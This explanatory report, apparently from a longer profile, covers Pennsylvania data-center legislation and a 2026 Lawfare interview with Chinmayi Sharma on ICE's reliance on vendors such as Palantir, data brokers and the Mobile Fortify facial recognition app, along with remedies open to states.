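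Democrats who flipped seats in November say they will prioritize regulating data centers in 2027, according to Rizzo's *Data Center Outrage Swept Pennsylvania Democrats Into Office. What Comes Next?* (2026). Altoona Mirror's *House energy chair drafts data center bill* (2026) reports that House energy committee chair Elizabeth Fiedler was already drafting a bill in September to put parts of Shapiro's order into law. The legislature's two-year session ended on 30 November, so lawmakers will have to reintroduce any bill that had not passed. Until they pass one, the rule that local approval must come first depends on an executive order, which a governor can withdraw without a vote.

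## 2026: automated immigration enforcement

McBrien's interview with Chinmayi Sharma came out on 30 April 2026. Sharma teaches at Fordham Law School and is one of Lawfare's contributing editors. She and Sam Adler, a Fordham law student, had drafted a law review article called "Immigration Enforcement Intermediaries", about the companies that sell data and software to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and its parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). They think these vendors now let the federal government work around states and towns.

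This is McBrien's only known AI interview of 2026. Kevin Frazier interviewed Nat Purser and two other guests for *The Policy Implications of the AI Vibe Shift* (2026), and Daniel Byman interviewed Antonia Juelich and Tricia Bacon for *How Terrorist Groups are Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026). McBrien hosted *Military Education and American Manhood with Jasper Craven* (McBrien, Craven and Patja, 2026) in June, but that episode was about a book on military schooling.

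### How the system arose

McBrien began with the article's phrase "code-based Leviathan" and asked what the current system is and how it came about. In the transcript from McBrien and colleagues, Sharma started with the states. The Constitution does not let the federal government force states to help enforce immigration law, though states may not obstruct it. For a long time the government had too few officers and too little information to enforce the law without the states, so they could bargain over what help and information they would give. Vendors now sell the government much of that information, along with software that does some of the enforcement work.

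Sharma said that generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, did not cause the change, though many people assume it did. Her earlier work supports her. *The National Vetting Enterprise* (Sharma, 2019) described a DHS proposal for machine learning software that would monitor immigrants continuously. DHS backed away from the software in May 2018 after public outrage and asked for contract labor instead. General Dynamics won the contract that August, about four years before ChatGPT was released.

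Sharma gave more weight to interoperability, the ability of different companies' products to exchange data. Lawyers usually like interoperability because it stops a big company from locking out small ones, and Sharma has argued for it in other fields. In immigration enforcement, it lets a small company with one kind of data, such as social media posts, connect to the government's system. If that company has second thoughts and leaves, another can replace it.

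She traced the demand for this data to the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which officials began to treat immigration as a national security problem. Looking for hidden threats among millions of people takes a lot of data. McBrien gave a similar history to The Intercept (2025), calling the creation of DHS in 2002 "a pivotal moment", when the government started to see immigration less as a civil matter and more as a security concern.

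Sharma may exaggerate how much the states have lost. She said herself that deporting people on the scale the administration wants still takes many officers, so a state that refuses to lend its police keeps some leverage, though it has lost more of its control over information.

### Palantir and the hub-and-spokes model

McBrien said the immigration system is so large that it is hard to picture, and suggested starting with one vendor. He asked why the article began with Palantir, which also makes the Maven targeting software. Sharma replied that Palantir is the one company the system cannot easily do without. She and Adler compare the system to a wheel, with Palantir's software as the hub and the data sources as the spokes.

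The oldest part of the hub is Investigative Case Management, a database that DHS bought from Palantir in 2014. Sharma put the price at about $42 million. The database combined records on immigrants so that officials could search them and decide whom to pursue first. In April 2025 ICE hired Palantir to build ImmigrationOS on top of it. According to Sharma, ImmigrationOS can take in data from other agencies and vendors, as long as they use the formats Palantir requires. Palantir's software then analyzes all the data together.

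Some of the spokes are government databases. The Migration Policy Institute describes how the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, got into sensitive databases across the government and removed barriers agencies had put up partly for privacy. State and local records are another source, and companies supply the rest. Adler mentioned Thomson Reuters, which sells a database of personal records called CLEAR, and Flock, which makes cameras that read license plates.

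Even if a city refuses to tell ICE where a resident lives, ICE can get the information elsewhere. Sharma and Adler call this the leaky sanctuary problem. Suppose the resident's electric company has sold its customer list to a data broker, and a camera in the next town has photographed the resident's car outside a warehouse every weekday morning. ICE can buy the address from the broker and get the plate readings from the camera company or a cooperative police department. An officer can then use software to match the two records and learn where the resident lives and works, and when to find them.

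At the end of the process, an officer gets a list or a map. Sharma described ELITE, a Palantir tool that combines data from many sources, including tips from the public, and marks areas where ICE is likely to find a lot of people it wants. It can also show a file on each person, with a photo, address, phone number, workplace and the names of others in the household.

Public records support the basic facts about ImmigrationOS. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project lists ICE's $30 million award notice. *ICE to Use ImmigrationOS by Palantir, a New AI System* (Hubbard, 2025) reports that Palantir had to deliver a prototype by 25 September 2025 and that the contract runs until September 2027. Sharma said that spending on this kind of technology was accelerating. These two contracts alone don't show that, since ImmigrationOS started out cheaper than the 2014 database, though the $30 million was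 only the initial amount.

Documented's *Immigrant Advocates Are Targeting Tech* (2025) reports that ICE wants "near real-time visibility" into immigrants' movements, including who has overstayed a visa and who has left voluntarily. According to TechSpot, supporters inside the government call the system a long-overdue modernization of fragmented, manual work. Sharma also describes a shift from a manual system to an automated one. They disagree about whether the fragmentation was just a nuisance. It slowed ICE down, but it also meant that an officer who wanted another agency's records had to ask someone who could refuse.

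Palantir tells its critics that it does not collect data and is therefore not a surveillance company. Adler brought this up in a conversation with the editor of Tech Policy Press, *Why Palantir's ImmigrationOS Endangers Democracy and the Rule of Law* (Hendrix, 2026). He thought it might be true, but said that Palantir makes other people's data usable for surveillance. In the example of the resident and the city, ICE could not have done much with the electric company's list or the camera's photographs alone.

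### Errors and overselling

McBrien said he was struck by the article's point that people fear these tools because they are powerful, but vendors often oversell them, and the mistakes may do even more harm. Sharma agreed. She said a system that could find everyone who had broken immigration law would be frightening, but a shoddy one is worse, because ICE sends masked agents to people's doors based on its results. She also thought vendors had little reason to improve their products, because once an agency has organized its work around one, replacing it costs so much that the agency keeps renewing the contract.

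Her main example was Mobile Fortify, ICE's facial recognition app. An officer points a phone at someone, and the app compares the face with a bank of 200 million images, according to 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images*. If it finds a match, the officer sees a name, date of birth and nationality, and whether an immigration judge has decided that the person should leave the country. In a leaked email from 2025, ICE told officers to use the app on people they could not identify.

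Sharma said there were reported cases of people showing agents a birth certificate and agents replying that they had to trust the app. A statement by Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, supports part of this. Common Dreams quotes him as saying that ICE officials told the committee an apparent match was a "definitive" finding of a person's status, and that an officer "may ignore evidence of American citizenship", including a birth certificate. This permits officers to trust the app over a document but does not require them to, and the statement does not show how often they have done so.

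There is better evidence that the app makes mistakes. In Oregon in 2025, officers used it on a woman they had detained, and it returned two different names, both wrong. 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* bases this account on a border official's testimony. Since the two names could not both be right, officers should have been able to see that at least one result was not definitive.

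The size of the image bank makes false matches more likely. If the software wrongly matched one pair of faces in a million (a made-up rate), a search of 200 million images would produce about 200 wrong candidates. A correct match can also mislead, because the government's record of that person may be out of date. Just Futures Law (2026), a legal group that works with immigrants, warns of both problems. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union points out that police departments widely accept that they need to treat face matches with care.

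Sharma acknowledged that nobody outside the government knows how often the app is wrong, so it is hard to say whether its errors do more harm than accurate surveillance would. A more accurate app would have helped the woman in Oregon, but it would not address Sharma's other complaint that an agency able to pursue only 10 people out of 100,000 has a great deal of freedom in choosing them, and there is plenty of evidence that it does not choose at random.

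### The case for outsourcing

McBrien then raised the counterargument that governments routinely hire private companies for important work, sometimes to the public's great benefit. He added that Americans had elected an administration that campaigned on deportation numbers the government could not reach without contractors. He asked what was wrong or right about this argument.

Sharma's reply was mostly about accountability. Congress debates bills, and agencies have to publish many proposed rules for public comment. A contract goes through neither process, even if its technical specifications determine whom ICE pursues. Software also replaces officials who might have used their own judgment, refused an order, talked to Congress or leaked a document. She told Hendrix that almost all of the scariest things the public knows about immigration enforcement came from leaks and whistleblowers. When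 someone sues, a company can claim its algorithm is a trade secret, and the government can cite national security.

She also argued that even if the president should have complete control of the executive branch, voters need to know how the president is using that power. The usual justification for so much power is that voters chose the president, and without this information they cannot decide whether to choose someone else.

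This answers the point about the election well. People could vote for more deportations without wanting officers to trust an app over a birth certificate, and most voters in 2024 could not have had an opinion about software that ICE had not yet ordered. But Congress was more involved than Sharma suggested. In 2025 it approved more than $170 billion for the immigration crackdown, although it did not decide how much weight an officer should give a face match.

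Sharma's reply is weaker as an argument against outsourcing itself, because much of what she objects to is automation, whoever writes the code. If ICE's own programmers had written ImmigrationOS, it would still replace officials who might object, and the public would know just as little about its settings. Agencies don't usually ask for public comment on instructions to their own staff either. Using private vendors does add trade secrets, possible immunity from lawsuits and an incentive to sell more.

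Vendors face little of the competition that could at least make them try harder. DHS awarded Palantir contracts without considering other bidders, saying no other company could supply the same capabilities at the same cost and speed. ICE buys detention space in a similar way. The Brennan Center reports that President Trump's declaration of a border emergency in January 2025 let the agency largely stop competitive bidding and give contracts directly to two private prison companies, CoreCivic and GEO Group.

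McBrien's own view differs from the counterargument. In *The US Immigration Industrial Complex is a Threat to Everyone*, he accepts that governments often outsource for innocuous reasons, but argues that relying on companies for immigration enforcement leads to less oversight and more abuse. He also thinks contractors can weaken the government's own expertise until it has no choice but to hire them again.

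That article promotes *Deportation, Inc.*, a series of short investigative videos by Lawfare and SITU Research on the business of immigration enforcement. SITU is a group of architects, computer scientists and researchers. The first chapter, on detention, came out in December 2025, with a podcast episode that McBrien hosted. The second, on deportation, followed in September 2026. On its *Deportation, Inc.* page, SITU promises episodes in the fall or winter of 2026 on surveillance and data collection, the part of the business closest to Sharma's article.

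### Use beyond immigration

McBrien then asked whether the tools would spread to other parts of government, and whether this was already happening. Sharma expected them to spread and thought it had begun. She said cities and states are short of money, so they buy ready-made versions of products that a vendor first built for the federal government. The buyers may not realize that they are also getting the federal government's policy choices.

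She gave an example of how software can contain a policy: a tool that recommends whether ICE should detain someone or release them while their case continues. Around 2017, ICE changed the tool overnight so that it no longer recommended release, and the public found out only years later. Officers could still legally release people, but an officer who followed the tool's advice would now detain everyone, and automation bias makes it likely that many did. How many people ICE detained as a result depends on how often officers overruled the tool before and after the change, which neither Sharma nor Adler addressed.

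She also worried that people get used to surveillance. License plate cameras no longer seem strange, and a city that has come to depend on them finds them hard to give up. She told Hendrix that in Troy, New York, as she recalled it, the city council let the contract with Flock lapse and the mayor declared an emergency to keep the cameras running. The mayor denied that the city was sharing the data with ICE.

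In the license plate example, however, the data moved in the opposite direction to the one McBrien asked about. Cities bought the cameras for ordinary policing, and immigration officers got access later. Mobile Fortify is a better example of an immigration tool that affects other people. DHS does not let anyone refuse a scan and keeps the photos for 15 years, even those of citizens, according to 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App*.

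### What states can do

McBrien called Sharma's account "a pretty bleak picture" and asked what she proposed. Most of her ideas were for states and cities. The main legal obstacle is intergovernmental immunity, a doctrine that stops states from regulating the federal government or singling out those who do business with it. Adler told Hendrix about a local government that tried to stop companies from fueling ICE's deportation flights at its airfield. A federal appeals court ruled against the local government. States therefore face the least legal risk when they limit what they themselves collect, buy and share.

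One proposal was to ban police from using facial recognition and other biometric surveillance, since police can pass on whatever they collect. Such a ban would not stop ICE from using Mobile Fortify, an app that searches both state law enforcement and federal databases. A state could try to withhold its own records, but the app could still search images held by DHS and the State Department. Sharma called a ban an important but small step.

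States could also write stronger privacy rights into their constitutions and say explicitly that these rights cover immigrants. These rights would restrain a state's own police and agencies, but they would be much harder to enforce against federal officers. Adler thought it very unlikely that courts would let people sue federal officers for violating a state constitution.

He had more hope for lawsuits over federal rights. In *Bivens* (1971), the Supreme Court allowed people to sue federal officers for damages for violating their constitutional rights, but later rulings allow very few such suits. Illinois has passed a law, which Adler called the Illinois Bivens Act, that lets people bring these claims under state law, and Vermont was considering one. People could bring these lawsuits only after the harm, and mainly against the officers who make arrests. Someone ICE detained because of a bad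 match might still have trouble finding out how the software produced it.

Sharma put the most emphasis on cutting off ICE's access to data. Many cities' contracts already forbid vendors to share data with ICE, but she called these restrictions "paper thin". Police officers in sanctuary cities, which limit their cooperation with ICE, have passed on information anyway. A state may also sell records to a data broker that sells them to ICE, or post them on a website where anyone can copy them. She wanted states to stop using vendors that work with ICE and to stop giving them residents' data. Brokers would still keep the records they already have, and a city that gave up its license plate cameras could no longer use them to find stolen cars.

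She went further with Hendrix, saying that she did not know why data brokers should exist at all. But she admitted that a ban would probably fail in court because of how judges have been interpreting the First Amendment.

Pressure on companies is another option, and it has worked at least once. According to McBrien's article, Avelo Airlines said in January 2026 that it would stop flying deportation charters for ICE, following boycotts and protests by customers and flight attendants' unions. Other airlines can fly those routes, though, and interoperability makes most data vendors just as easy to replace. Palantir is harder to replace, but Sharma suspected the government might be able to use its national security powers to keep the company from leaving. She compared this to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

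Sharma ended with shareholder pressure, a tactic that is not in the article. BCGEU, a Canadian union that owns shares in Thomson Reuters, has used its shareholder rights since 2020 to press the company about its work with ICE. According to Sharma, Thomson Reuters says it provides information for serious criminal investigations and does not cooperate with ICE on immigration enforcement, but she said reporting suggested otherwise. The union has proposed an assessment of the company's effect on human rights, but as a minority shareholder it cannot pass the proposals alone. Even a thorough assessment would not end a contract, though it could reveal what the company sells to ICE.

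Congress could restrict ICE directly, without having to get around intergovernmental immunity. Thompson has introduced House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Realigning Mobile Phone Biometrics for American Privacy Protection Act*, which would limit the use of Mobile Fortify. A fact sheet on the bill describes it as a response to an "unproven" app and lists only Democrats as original cosponsors.
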